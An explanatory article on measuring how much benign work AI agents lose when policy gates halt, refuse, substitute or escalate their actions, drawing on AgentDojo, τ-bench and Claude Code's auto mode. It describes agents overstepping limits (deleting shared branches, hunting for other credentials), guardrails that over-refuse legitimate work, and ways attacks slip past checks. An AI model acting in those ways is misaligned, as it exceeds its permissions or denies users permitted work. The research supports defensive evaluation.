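# How much benign work AI agents lose when a policy halts, refuses, replaces or escalates their actions

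## What is measured when an agent's action is refused

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions that search files, send email, query a database or run commands. The model reads the user's request and proposes a tool call. The surrounding software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then proposes another call, and this repeats until it writes a final reply. A run is everything from the request to that reply.

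Organizations that deploy agents rarely want to allow every action, so they write a policy, a set of rules that sort actions into permitted and forbidden. Some rules need only the action itself, such as a ban on writing to a certain folder. Others depend on what the agent did earlier. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a rule that requires authentication before access to data. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses a daily cap on the money an assistant may transfer to any one recipient, which a checker can apply only if it keeps a record of earlier transfers. *ActPlane* (2026), a system that enforces rules on coding agents, was tested on 38 rules chosen from 15 software repositories to cover both kinds, and 18 of them concerned a sequence of events.

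The gate is the component that checks each proposed action before it takes effect. Security researchers studied gates long before language models could use tools. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed mechanisms that watch a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. One example rule forbids sending a message after reading a file. To enforce it, the mechanism only has to remember whether a file has been read, and it accepts no send after the first read. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) described monitors that can also insert their own actions into the sequence.

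A gate that checks an agent's actions can respond to a forbidden one in four ways. In a *halt*, the run ends at the forbidden action. In an *error return*, the gate blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal message as the tool's result, and the run continues. In a *substitution*, the gate carries out a permitted action instead. In an *escalation*, the run waits while a human approves or refuses the action. The choice of response can matter a great deal to the person who wanted the work done, but it hardly affects which policies a gate can enforce. Schneider notes that replacing a bad step is "not materially different" from terminating the program, and Ray proves that the power to substitute does not enlarge the class of enforceable policies.

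### One email, four responses

Suppose a company has an agent that can search files, read them and send email. An employee asks it to email the third-quarter report to the firm's outside accountant. This task is benign, meaning that the employee is entitled to have it done and no attacker is involved. The company's policy includes a version of Schneider's rule that forbids the agent to email outside addresses once it has read a confidential file. The agent searches for "third quarter" and gets two hits. It first opens the wrong file, a payroll sheet marked confidential, then opens the report and proposes an email to the accountant with only the report attached. The gate intervenes because the agent has already read the payroll sheet.

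If the gate halts the run, the agent receives nothing, because it has no next turn. The employee finds the run stopped, with or without a notice, and must start again or send the email herself. In a benchmark, a scoring program inspects the simulated office after the run and marks the run as failed because the accountant's inbox is empty.

With an error return, the agent receives a message such as "blocked: no outside email after a confidential file" instead of "message sent". *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, uses this mechanism. It blocks the forbidden action and sends feedback to the agent, which proposes a revised action from the same state. In the payroll example, rewording the email will not help, because the agent has already read the payroll sheet. The agent could upload the report to a client portal, if the company has one and the policy permits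 it, or ask the employee to send the email. The employee sees the final reply and learns of the block only if the agent mentions it. The run's score depends on how the check is written. A check that looks for a message in the accountant's inbox will fail the portal upload, even though the accountant now has the report.

Suppose instead that the gate saves the message as a draft. Its designers then have to decide what to tell the agent. If the result is "saved as draft, not sent", the agent can tell the employee, who only has to click send. If the result is "sent", the agent will report success, and the employee will learn from the accountant that the message never arrived. The inbox is empty in both cases, so the scorer records the same failure, even though the first task is nearly finished and the second has failed without the employee being told.

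When an action is escalated, the employee or a security officer gets a prompt showing the proposed email and the reason for the objection. If that person approves, the agent receives an ordinary "message sent" and may have no sign that the email was escalated. The scorer records the same pass as it would without a gate and does not count the minute of human attention. If nobody answers, the run stalls. Automated benchmarks have no real human to ask, so the experimenter must supply a stand-in, whose answers largely determine the result.

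Products can combine these responses. The automatic permission mode in Claude Code, a coding agent, first responds to a denied action by returning an error. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the model and escalates to the human, or terminates the process if no human is available, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A figure for the "gate" in such a product therefore measures its particular sequence of responses.

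### How AgentDojo and τ-bench score a run

Two benchmarks recur in the research on gates. The first, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates four workplaces: an office suite with email, calendar and cloud drive, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Its 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a text file, take up to 18 tool calls. Its 27 attacker goals include sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace gives 629 attacked cases. The attacks use prompt injection, which places the attacker's instruction inside material that the agent's own tools return, such as an email or a web page. Each user task and each attacker goal has a short deterministic program that inspects the workplace after the run to check whether the task or goal was achieved. The suite has since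 grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

The user tasks also run without any attack, and this gives the basic measure of how much legitimate work survives a gate:

$$\text{benign utility}=\frac{\text{benign tasks completed with the gate in place}}{\text{benign tasks run}}$$

The attacked cases supply two further rates:

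$$\text{utility under attack}=\frac{\text{attacked runs that complete the user's task}}{\text{attacked runs}}$$

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{attacked runs that reach the attacker's goal}}{\text{attacked runs}}$$

Authors define the first of these differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count a completed user task only if the run has no adversarial side effects, whereas Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, count it whether or not harm occurred. A run that pays the user's bill but also empties the account would score 0 under the first definition and 1 under the second.

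The second benchmark, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), tests customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The agent's prompt includes a policy document for the domain, and a second language model plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the single correct final state and that the agent's replies contained the required facts. The tools enforce some of the rules, so the benchmark has a simple form of error return built in. For example, the agent gets an error message if it tries to exchange an order that has not been delivered. Other rules, such as the baggage allowance for each membership tier, appear only in the policy document, so the agent can break them. The agent can also transfer the customer to a human.

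*MUA-RL* (2025) describes a successor, τ²-bench, which adds 114 telecom tasks in which both the customer and the agent have tools. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports that after revisions this family of benchmarks still contains tasks that are unsolvable or lack a fixed correct answer.

For a study of gates, the most important difference between the two benchmarks is where the policy comes from. AgentDojo has no rule book for its workplaces, so whoever tests a gate on it supplies the policy, and the false blocks reflect that policy as much as the gate. In τ-bench, the rules are part of the task. For example, a customer might ask to change a basic-economy flight. The airline forbids this, so the correct outcome is to decline and offer to cancel and rebook. If the agent tries to make the change anyway, a gate that blocks it could turn a failed task into a completed one.

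### False blocks and correct blocks

A *false block* is an objection to an action that was authorized. Blocking the accountant email was not a false block under the rule as written, because the gate applied that rule correctly. It still looks like a clear case of one because the company wants its accountant to have the report, the employee asked for it, and no payroll data was attached.

Studies differ on which interventions count as errors. Ray defines the utility loss of a gate as the probability that it alters an action, given that the action complies with the policy. *ActPlane* likewise counts a false positive when the system blocks a compliant sequence of actions. By these definitions, a gate that perfectly enforces a crude rule makes no errors, even if the rule blocks harmless work. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business software, pairs risky runs with matching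 harmless ones and counts any block, rewrite or escalation of a harmless run as a false positive. This is closer to what an employee would call a mistake. But it also counts an escalation that a human approves in two seconds, so it measures interference and gives little information about whether the task was still completed.

A block on a benign task can be correct. If the agent had attached the payroll sheet along with the report, the employee's request would have been just as legitimate, but blocking the action would have been correct. Agents trigger many of these *correct blocks* without an attacker's involvement. In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. In another, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other credentials.

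Correct blocks complicate the baseline too. Without a gate, the email carrying the payroll sheet goes out, the report arrives, and a scorer that checks only for the report records a success. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this sort in τ-bench, where an agent can process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, break the policy, and still pass. If a gate then prevents that completion, benign utility falls, though nobody has lost anything they were entitled to. Dantas and colleagues recommend a stricter measure, the safe success rate, which counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and kept the policy throughout:

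$$\text{safe success rate}=\frac{\text{tasks completed correctly with the policy kept}}{\text{tasks run}}$$

### What to divide by

A false-block rate means little until its denominator is known. There are two in common use:

$$\text{false-block rate per action}=\frac{\text{authorized actions the gate objected to}}{\text{authorized actions proposed}}$$

$$\text{false-block rate per run}=\frac{\text{benign runs with at least one false block}}{\text{benign runs}}$$

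If a gate wrongly blocks 20 of the 2,000 authorized actions in 100 benign runs of 20 actions each, the per-action rate is 1%. The per-run rate depends on how the blocks are distributed. It is 20% if they fall in 20 different runs, but 2% if they fall in only two because the agent tried to send the same email ten times in each. Ten times as many users are affected in the first case. Longer runs can widen the gap between the two rates. The enforcement response also affects the count, since a halt allows at most one block per run, while returning an error allows many.

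Published rates per action and per session can differ widely. Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. At the software company Gusto, one team found that roughly 10% of its session transcripts included a denial, according to Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on the vendor's own site. The Gusto figure is 25 times higher, but the two do not conflict, because they come from different users and the Gusto figure includes correct blocks as well as false ones. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites earlier work in which formal monitors fired on 29.3% of benign runs. This rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.4% because it counts runs rather than actions.

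What the Gusto team counted is close to *exposure*, which includes objections of both kinds. Its companion, the *recovery rate*, tells us what became of the runs that met a block:

$$\text{exposure}=\frac{\text{benign runs with at least one objection}}{\text{benign runs}}$$

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{runs with at least one block that still complete the task}}{\text{runs with at least one block}}$$

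*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports enough to calculate exposure and recovery rates for a gate called FORGE on τ²-bench. Exposure is the share of trials with at least one denied call, and recovery is the share of those trials that still succeeded. In the airline domain, FORGE denied 93 calls in 68 of 600 trials, and 52 of the 68 succeeded, which gives an exposure of 11.3% and a recovery rate of 76.5%. In retail, it denied 153 calls in 131 of 1,368 trials, and 108 of the 131 succeeded, which gives 9.6% and 82.4%. The paper classes the denied calls as attempted policy violations, such as cancelling an ineligible reservation, so these exposures should not be read as false-block rates.

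Exposure $E$ and recovery rate $R$ fit together with benign utility $U$. Writing $u$ for the completion rate among runs that met no block,

$$U=(1-E)\,u+E\,R.$$

With an exposure of 10%, a recovery rate of 50% and 80% completion elsewhere, benign utility is 77%. The three-point difference from 80% measures the gate's effect only if the blocked runs would otherwise have succeeded as often as the rest. They might have succeeded less often, because an agent that runs into a rule may already be confused or may have a harder task.

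### Completion lost and gained

The way around this problem is to run the same tasks twice, with the gate and without it, and compare task by task. Let $L$ be the number of tasks completed only without the gate, $G$ the number completed only with it, and $N$ the number of tasks. Then

$$\text{completion loss}=\frac{L-G}{N}.$$

If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without a gate and 75 with one, the net loss is five percentage points. That could mean it lost five tasks and gained none, or lost fifteen and gained ten. In the second case, either the gate changed the outcome of many more tasks or the agent's results vary from run to run.

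Erratic agents are common, so the second explanation needs to be ruled out. The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024 solved over 60% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%. Even without a gate, comparing two runs of that agent would show some tasks lost and others gained. Attributing the changes to the gate therefore requires several runs per task. Pairing does help with a benchmark's broken tasks, because an unsolvable task fails both with and without the gate and so counts as neither lost nor gained.

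How often a gate flags an agent's actions is a poor guide to how much benign work the agent loses. *AgentGuard* (2026) compares a coding agent with and without guardrails that its developers derived from records of abnormal runs. The guarded agent refused too much in 58 of 300 cases, or 19.3%. Benign completion fell from 49.0% to 42.0%, a drop of seven percentage points, or 14.3% of the original level. The rate of excessive refusal is well over twice the net loss, presumably in part because an agent that completes only half its work would have failed some of the refused tasks anyway. Ray found a wider gap in attacked AgentDojo runs with a small model as the agent. One gate flagged 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. Equal scores can also be misleading, as Singh and Srinivasa observed identical success counts despite different refusals of benign requests.

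An easier method would be to go through recordings of runs without a gate and mark the actions a gate would have stopped. This can give a per-action false-block rate and find the first block in each run, but it cannot give the completion loss, because a recording does not show what the agent would have done after a refusal. Ray describes two hypothetical systems that behave identically without a gate and whose checkers have identical error rates. They differ only after a block, when one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation, so no analysis of ungated recordings can tell them apart. In Ray's paired reruns of 389 cases, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and five succeeded only with it.

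Completion also has a price. The total bill includes the runs that failed, so the useful quantity is

$$\text{cost per completed task}=\frac{\text{total spending on all runs}}{\text{tasks completed}}.$$

Yao and colleagues paid $0.38 per retail task for their best agent, or about $0.62 per completed task at its 61.2% success rate, not counting the simulated customer. Input text made up 95.9% of the agent's bill, mainly because of the long policy and tool descriptions in its prompt. Most of the cost of an extra turn after an error return therefore comes from processing the input again rather than generating the agent's reply.

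A halt can lower the cost per run while raising the cost per completed task. If 100 runs cost 40 cents each and 80 succeed, each completed task costs 50 cents. If a gate halts ten of those runs halfway, eight of which would have succeeded, spending falls from $40 to $38, completed tasks fall from 80 to 72, and the cost per completed task rises to 53 cents. With escalation, the larger expense may be the reviewer's time, which isn't on the model provider's invoice. At a wage of $60 an hour, one minute spent reading an approval prompt costs a dollar, more than two and a half times the τ-bench agent's cost for a whole task.

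## Ending the run at the first forbidden action

Halting is the oldest of the four responses and the easiest to specify, because the policy writer doesn't have to word a refusal, design a substitute action or keep a reviewer on call. Schneider's monitors already worked this way in 2000, and agent systems still offer the option. Singh and Srinivasa note in their survey of earlier work that AgentSpec, a language for writing rules about an agent's actions, offers "stop" as a response, along with asking the user to inspect the action and substituting another one.

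A halted run is also never longer than the same run without a gate, because the two are identical up to the forbidden action, where the halted run ends. If the gate returns an error instead, the run can be longer, because the agent may try a second route and then a third, reprocessing its whole history at each turn, and still fail. Sometimes there is no other route. In Singh and Srinivasa's main experiments, a sandbox without network access made a coding agent fail 14 of 32 benign runs, and all 14 required an upload. Halting at the refused upload would have lost the same 14 runs but avoided any turns that followed.

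The best argument for halting is that every gate misses some violations, so an agent that keeps attempting them after a refusal has more chances to get one through. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Craft to Kernel*, built a gate called Arbiter-K, which classifies each proposed action and tracks whether untrusted data has influenced it. Installed on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, it missed about 7% of 1,914 dangerous actions taken from recordings of successful attacks. If each attempt independently had a 7% chance of passing, an agent allowed ten attempts would get through at least once in about 52% of runs, compared with 7% for an agent allowed only one. Real attempts would not be independent, since a gate that catches one version of an email will probably catch a near copy. But a refusal message can also help the agent find a version that passes. One check that Singh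 and Srinivasa tested refused any upload containing a complete line from a file of secrets, and two attacks got past it by sending the secret value without the rest of its line.

Halting also protects against harmful actions that the policy permits. A rule that checks only where a request goes will let an agent send a password to an approved service, as happened in Singh and Srinivasa's tests. If the agent has already attempted something forbidden, its operator has reason to distrust its permitted actions too. A cap on denials is a compromise that allows a few retries. Claude Code, for example, stops after three denials in a row.

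Another advantage of halting is that an operator can use recordings of ungated runs to estimate how many benign tasks it would lose. This is impossible when the policy returns an error, because the error can change what the agent proposes next, which is the problem Ray warns about. After a halt, the agent proposes nothing. The operator finds the first action the policy would forbid in each recorded benign run, then counts the runs with such an action that went on to succeed. Halting would have lost those tasks, except any the agent had already finished before that action.

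However, a halt does not undo earlier actions. If an airline's agent cancels a customer's ticket to rebook it, and the gate then wrongly blocks the new booking, ending the run there leaves the customer without a flight. This is worse than if the agent had never started, but a benchmark records an ordinary failure either way.

### How false blocks compound

Suppose a benign run needs $n$ actions, the gate checks all of them, and each has the same probability $q$ of meeting a false block, regardless of what happened to the others. A halting gate leaves the run untouched only if every action passes:

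$$P_{\text{halt}}=(1-q)^n$$

With an error return, a false block costs the task only if the agent fails to get around it. If the agent succeeds with probability $r$ after each block, then each action has a probability $q(1-r)$ of sinking the task, and the share of runs that survive is about

$$P_{\text{error}}=\bigl(1-q(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

The table uses $q=0.4\%$, the rate Anthropic reported for Claude Code's classifier, and assumes $r=90\%$.

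| Checked actions in the run | Runs that survive a halting gate | Runs that survive with error returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 99.6% |
| 18 | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 82% | 98% |
| 200 | 45% | 92% |
| 500 | 13% | 82% |

A gate that correctly allows 99.6% of authorized actions ends more than half of benign runs that are 200 actions long. The overall completion rate is the share of runs that the gate doesn't cause to fail, multiplied by the agent's success rate. An agent that would complete 80% of its tasks without a gate completes about 36% if the gate halts the run and 74% if it returns an error.

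The $r$ in the formula applies to each block separately, whereas the recovery rate defined earlier counts a run once, however many blocks it has. If 90% of all blocked runs recover, error returns preserve about 94% of the 200-action runs instead of 92%. The difference is small here because a run has only 0.8 false blocks on average, but it grows when more blocks occur in the same run.

Most of this loss doesn't show up in short benchmarks. AgentDojo's longest tasks take 18 tool calls, so halting would end only 7% of runs on even those tasks under these assumptions. A developer who tested a halting gate on AgentDojo and then deployed it on 200-action coding sessions would lose a much larger share of runs than the test suggested.

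A more accurate gate would end fewer benign runs, but to preserve 95% of 200-action runs under a halt, the false-block rate must fall to about 0.026%, or one authorized action in 3,900. That is roughly a sixteenth of Anthropic's figure. Ray shows that, for a fixed amount of information about each action, every rate of missed violations has a lowest achievable false-block rate. A gate already at that limit can reduce its false blocks only by missing more violations or using better information. An operator who chooses halting because it is strict may therefore have to make the gate more lenient so that enough benign runs finish.

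### When the same tasks attract the blocks

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that false blocks occur at random. In practice, a rule about outside email affects only tasks that involve outside email. If the false-block rate still averages 0.4% over 200-action runs, but all the false blocks fall on 5% of tasks, halting loses at most 5% of tasks, compared with 55% in the random case.

The advantage of an error return shrinks too. The affected runs now average 16 false blocks each. If the agent has an independent 90% chance of getting around each block, it gets past all 16 only about a fifth of the time, so error returns lose about 4% of tasks, compared with 5% for halting. If the 16 blocks are really one obstacle that the agent keeps running into, a single workaround may be enough, and a 90% chance of finding one would reduce the loss from error returns to 0.5%.

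Some evidence suggests that false blocks cluster. Wen and colleagues replayed 312 benign steps on OpenClaw. The framework's own rules blocked 22 of them, and adding Arbiter-K raised the number to 35. The additional false blocks were concentrated in delegation to other sessions, changes to calendars and interfaces, and communication with outsiders. Browsing, document analysis and file handling almost always went through. Together, the rules and Arbiter-K blocked 7.5% of the steps taken from AgentDojo but 28% of the 57 cases that the researchers had written themselves. The cases are few and the researchers selected them, so the rates may not carry over to ordinary use, but they are hard to reconcile with a uniform $q$.

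The Gusto team's figure weakly supports the same conclusion. If Anthropic's 0.4% block rate applied there and blocks fell at random, a 10% share of sessions with a denial would imply about 26 checked actions per session. Longer sessions would suggest either that blocks cluster or that Gusto's users have a lower block rate.

The per-action rate can be badly misleading, so exposure is a better guide to how much benign work halting loses. Halting cannot lose more benign runs than the gate flags. In the FORGE results on τ²-bench, ending each run at its first denial would have put every run that recovered from a denial at risk, which could have lowered completion by up to 8.7 percentage points in the airline domain and 7.9 in retail. Those denials were correct, so halting can lose a lot of benign work even when the gate never misapplies its policy.

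Clustering also determines whether it helps to start again. The employee in the payroll example might restart her agent and see it open the right file first. If false blocks are random, repeated restarts eventually finish every task. With $q=0.4\%$, a 200-action task takes

$$\frac{(1-q)^{-n}-1}{q}\approx 307$$

proposed actions on average, including those in the abandoned attempts. That is 54% more than an uninterrupted run, which may be tolerable if restarting is automatic and the actions are safe to repeat. If the policy blocks something that the task always requires, every restart ends at the same place. Random blocks thus make halting costly in repeated work, while clustered blocks make it costly for a small group of users who may never get their task done.

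### What an early halt throws away

A restarted agent has to search the same folders and read the same files again. Wen and colleagues object to halting for this reason and propose returning feedback so that the agent can continue with what it has already gathered. They estimated how much the agent could keep, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and providers charge for.

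The estimate uses recordings of attacked runs in which the agent was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In each recording, the researchers found the first dangerous action that Arbiter-K correctly blocked and compared the number of tokens before it with the number in the complete run.

| Benchmark | Correctly blocked cases | Average position of the blocked action | Share of the full run's tokens before the block | Average feedback message |
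|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 279 | Step 3.0 | 58.3% | 303 tokens |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 743 | Step 2.0 | 73.8% | 250 tokens |

The percentages describe context that an agent could have kept. In this measurement, the researchers did not let an agent read the feedback and continue, so nobody knows how many tasks it would have completed. An agent that kept 74% of its context and then failed would have saved no work. The runs are also attacks that Arbiter-K was right to interrupt, and a false block in ordinary work could come at a very different point.

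The halts in these recordings would have discarded little work in absolute terms. In a closely related set of AgentDojo recordings, the agent had accumulated about 1,560 tokens on average when the attack took hold, and in Agent-SafetyBench about 640. Even the shorter feedback message would add substantially to a history of that size. Feedback has more of an advantage over halting in long runs, because the message need not get longer as the run does. Under the random-block assumption, a falsely halted 200-action run gets through about 87 actions on average before it ends, and a restart has to repeat them.

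Discarding the context can even be useful in an attacked run, because the context may contain the attacker's instructions, and an agent that continues will process them again at its next turn. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ending the session removes them. Another of their replays suggests that many more violations can follow the first. Across 539 recorded attacks, Arbiter-K combined with OpenClaw's own rules blocked 1,196 steps, with at least one block in 530 of the runs. If each run had ended at its first block, there would have been 530 blocks, and the other 666 forbidden steps would not have come up. Nothing had stopped the agent in the original recordings, however, and an agent that received refusals might not have proposed all of those steps.

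### AgentDojo's injection detector

The original AgentDojo experiments in 2024 included an early measurement of a defense that stops the agent. Debenedetti and colleagues added a small text classifier from the security company ProtectAI to an agent running on GPT-4o. Unlike a gate, which checks the action an agent is about to take, the classifier checked every tool output for prompt injections before the agent read it. According to the paper, it aborted the agent as soon as it detected anything.

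Without a defense, the agent completed 69% of benign tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the detector had "too many false positives" and significantly reduced this figure, whereas many of the other defenses they tried increased it. The risk of a false positive compounds in this design because the classifier checks at least ten texts in a task that reads ten emails, and one false positive ends the run.

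With the detector, completion in attacked runs fell from 50% to 21%, and the attack success rate was about 8%. Another defense, a tool filter, held the attack success rate to 7.5% without ending the run, and the agent still completed 56% of the users' tasks. The filter had the model choose the tools it needed before reading any outside data, and then withheld the others. It fails when the agent cannot plan its tools in advance, or when the user's task requires the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of the cases.

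The fall to 21% overstates the damage from false alarms. AgentDojo places its injections in material that the user's task requires the agent to read, so the agent would complete hardly any attacked tasks even if a perfect detector decided when to abort. The 21% probably includes runs in which the classifier missed the injection. Aborting on detection also lets anyone who can put a suspicious sentence in an agent's inbox stop its work, even if the attack has no chance of succeeding.

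All of this assumes that "aborts" in the paper means the run ends. A detector can instead withhold the flagged text and let the agent continue, which would be closer to returning an error. If the paper's detector did this, the lost tasks would include runs that continued without information they needed, and the figures would be a weaker measure of how much work is lost by halting.

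## Returning an error and letting the agent continue

Most false blocks should waste very little work if the agent can continue after a refusal. According to Anthropic, a false positive in Claude Code requires "a single retry". If each false block adds one retry, a 200-action run with a false-block rate of 0.4% would need less than one extra action on average. With a gate that halts the run and automatically restarts it, the run would need about 107 extra actions under the same random-block assumption.

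Returning an error also lets the agent continue with the rest of the task. Suppose the employee had asked the agent to email the report and to book a meeting with the accountant. Halting the agent at the email would also stop it from booking the meeting, whereas an agent that receives an error can still book it and then tell her that the email didn't go out.

A false block loses less benign work when the agent can continue than when it is halted, so an operator can also use a stricter gate. Anthropic's published error rates allow a rough estimate of this effect.

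### Claude Code's auto mode

Users of Claude Code originally had to approve every file edit and shell command. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a mode in which a second language model, called the classifier, makes most of these decisions before the actions run.

Many actions never reach the classifier. A fixed allowlist lets through tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching code, and users can add their own rules. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, such as blanket approval of shell commands. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip the classifier, because the user can review them in version control.

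The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might lead the classifier to approve something it shouldn't, and removes tool outputs because they might contain an attacker's text.

The check has two stages. The first gives a one-word verdict without any reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to block, the second stage reasons about the same action before deciding. Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions:

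| | False blocks on 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is a dangerous action that the agent attempts while trying to help, without the user's authorization. The second stage removes about 95% of the false blocks but more than doubles the misses on these actions. There were only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

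Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 10,000 calls that the false-block rate is based on include the file reads and project edits that bypass the classifier. If half of the calls bypassed it, the false-block rate among checked actions would be 0.8%, which is the rate that matters for how false blocks compound.

Suppose a run has 20 checked actions and the agent recovers from 90% of false blocks when it receives an error. With the first stage alone, 17% of runs would survive if a block halted the run, and 84% would survive if it returned an error. With both stages, 92% and 99% would survive. Error returns would therefore save most runs under the strict first stage, but about one in six would still fail. Anthropic chose the more lenient two-stage combination and accepted that it would miss more actions that should be blocked.

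The agent receives a refusal and an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. This makes sense after a correct block. For example, an agent that tried to delete branches on the shared server can delete the local ones instead.

The instruction is harder to follow after a false block, because the action was the right one and there may be no safer way to do the same thing. Anthropic's documentation lists pushing code to one's own repositories among the most common false positives. An agent that respects the block can only stop and ask. The user can then name the exact action in a message, which usually lets the classifier approve it, or add the repository to a list of trusted destinations. Either way, the user has to step in and the agent has to retry.

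The limits of three denials in a row and 20 in a session are meant for agents that persist after being denied. Random false blocks would rarely trigger them. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, it would take 5,000 checked actions on average to collect 20 denials, and the chance that any given three consecutive checks are all false blocks is about one in 16 million. A benign session that reaches a limit has therefore probably been blocked repeatedly for the same reason. The documentation likewise attributes repeated blocks mostly to missing information about the user's infrastructure.

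Reaching a limit on denials still brings in the human if there is one, but it no longer ends an unattended run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the denied action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This saves benign work, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts. *OSGuard* instead ends the run after a fixed number of rejected proposals and counts it as a failure.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 10% of Gusto sessions had a denial, but not how many of those sessions went on to complete their task. It says only that the agent "usually" finds a safer way or asks the user. Anthropic cites the 10% figure as evidence that auto mode works "without slowing legitimate tasks", but the figure can't show this without a completion rate. If agents recovered as often as they did under FORGE, about 2% of Gusto sessions would fail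 after a denial. If they recovered half the time, 5% would.

The same post reports that auto mode users among its business customers ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. But people who adopt auto mode may use the agent more, and the number of pull requests doesn't show what happened in the sessions with denials. The post's controlled study doesn't show this either, because it tested whether human approvers catch dangerous commands. All of these figures come from the company that sells the product.

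### When a gate raises completion

Blocking a forbidden change can also keep a task from failing, as in the basic-economy example. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, measured this effect on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. If nothing blocks the agent from cancelling a ticket against the rules, the tool reports success even though the task has already failed. In 78% of the failures they observed with a small model, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error.

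Their gate consists of four checks written in ordinary code, without a language model. The first blocks cancellations that break the rules on fares, timing, insurance or flights already taken. The second blocks incorrect baggage updates, the third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth blocks any change to a record the agent hasn't read. Each check compares the proposed call with the current database. If a check fails, the agent receives the reason.

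GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, attempted all 50 tasks five times. Completion rose from 74 of 250 runs to 105, or from 29.6% to 42.0%. A second experiment with 750 runs per condition gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, since the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. If the gate is responsible for the gain, the improvement should appear mainly in tasks where it blocked something, and it did:

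| Agent | Tasks | Completed without the gate | Completed with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26 tasks with at least one block | 18 of 130 runs (14%) | 43 of 130 (33%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 24 tasks with no block | 56 of 120 (47%) | 62 of 120 (52%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 18 tasks with at least one block | 30 of 90 (33%) | 60 of 90 (67%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 32 tasks with no block | 123 of 160 (77%) | 119 of 160 (74%) |

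The result for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, is less certain. Its overall gain was 10.4 percentage points, but Reddy and colleagues didn't replicate it, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

Some of the improvement comes from blocking forbidden actions rather than saving legitimate work. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with the gate passed all 16 runs, whereas agents without it passed at most one in 16. The correct outcome is to leave the reservation alone, so a block keeps the database correct even if the agent never finds another way to proceed. A halt would have protected the reservation just as well, although the customer would have received no explanation. Reddy and colleagues don't separate tasks like this from those where the agent had to recover and complete a legitimate request.

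In one task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same refusal from the gate and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2 did worse than before on three tasks in which the gate intervened. *AgentGuard* reports that reviewers found unfinished benign work in 55 of 300 runs, and it identifies giving up too early after a block as the main remaining problem.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution. Of the baggage check's 42 blocks, 40 stopped changes that the reference solution makes. All 161 of the cancellation check's blocks were correct, and they credit that check with nearly all of the gain, but their test of removing one check at a time from a five-check version supports this only weakly. Completion fell by two points without the cancellation check and rose by three to six points without any one of the others, including the passenger check, which had made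 no errors. Changes of this size may be noise.

The gain depends on how often the agent would otherwise make a forbidden change that goes through unnoticed. On eight tasks chosen because they had many such errors, the gain was 30 points instead of 12. On eight retail tasks, where the tools already reject many forbidden changes, completion fell from 40 of 64 runs to 37, mostly because a bug in the gate blocked corrected retries that the tool would have accepted.

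A larger experiment on τ²-bench fits this explanation. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate from 45 formally specified rules and tested it with five models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the airline, retail and telecom tasks. In 1,390 runs without the gate, they found only 28 in which forbidden calls had changed the database, so the gate had few unnoticed errors to prevent. The completion rate was 72.7% without the gate and 68.9% with a gate that returned a bare refusal. Some of the blocks were false by the benchmark's standard, because they came from two rules that are stricter than its policy.

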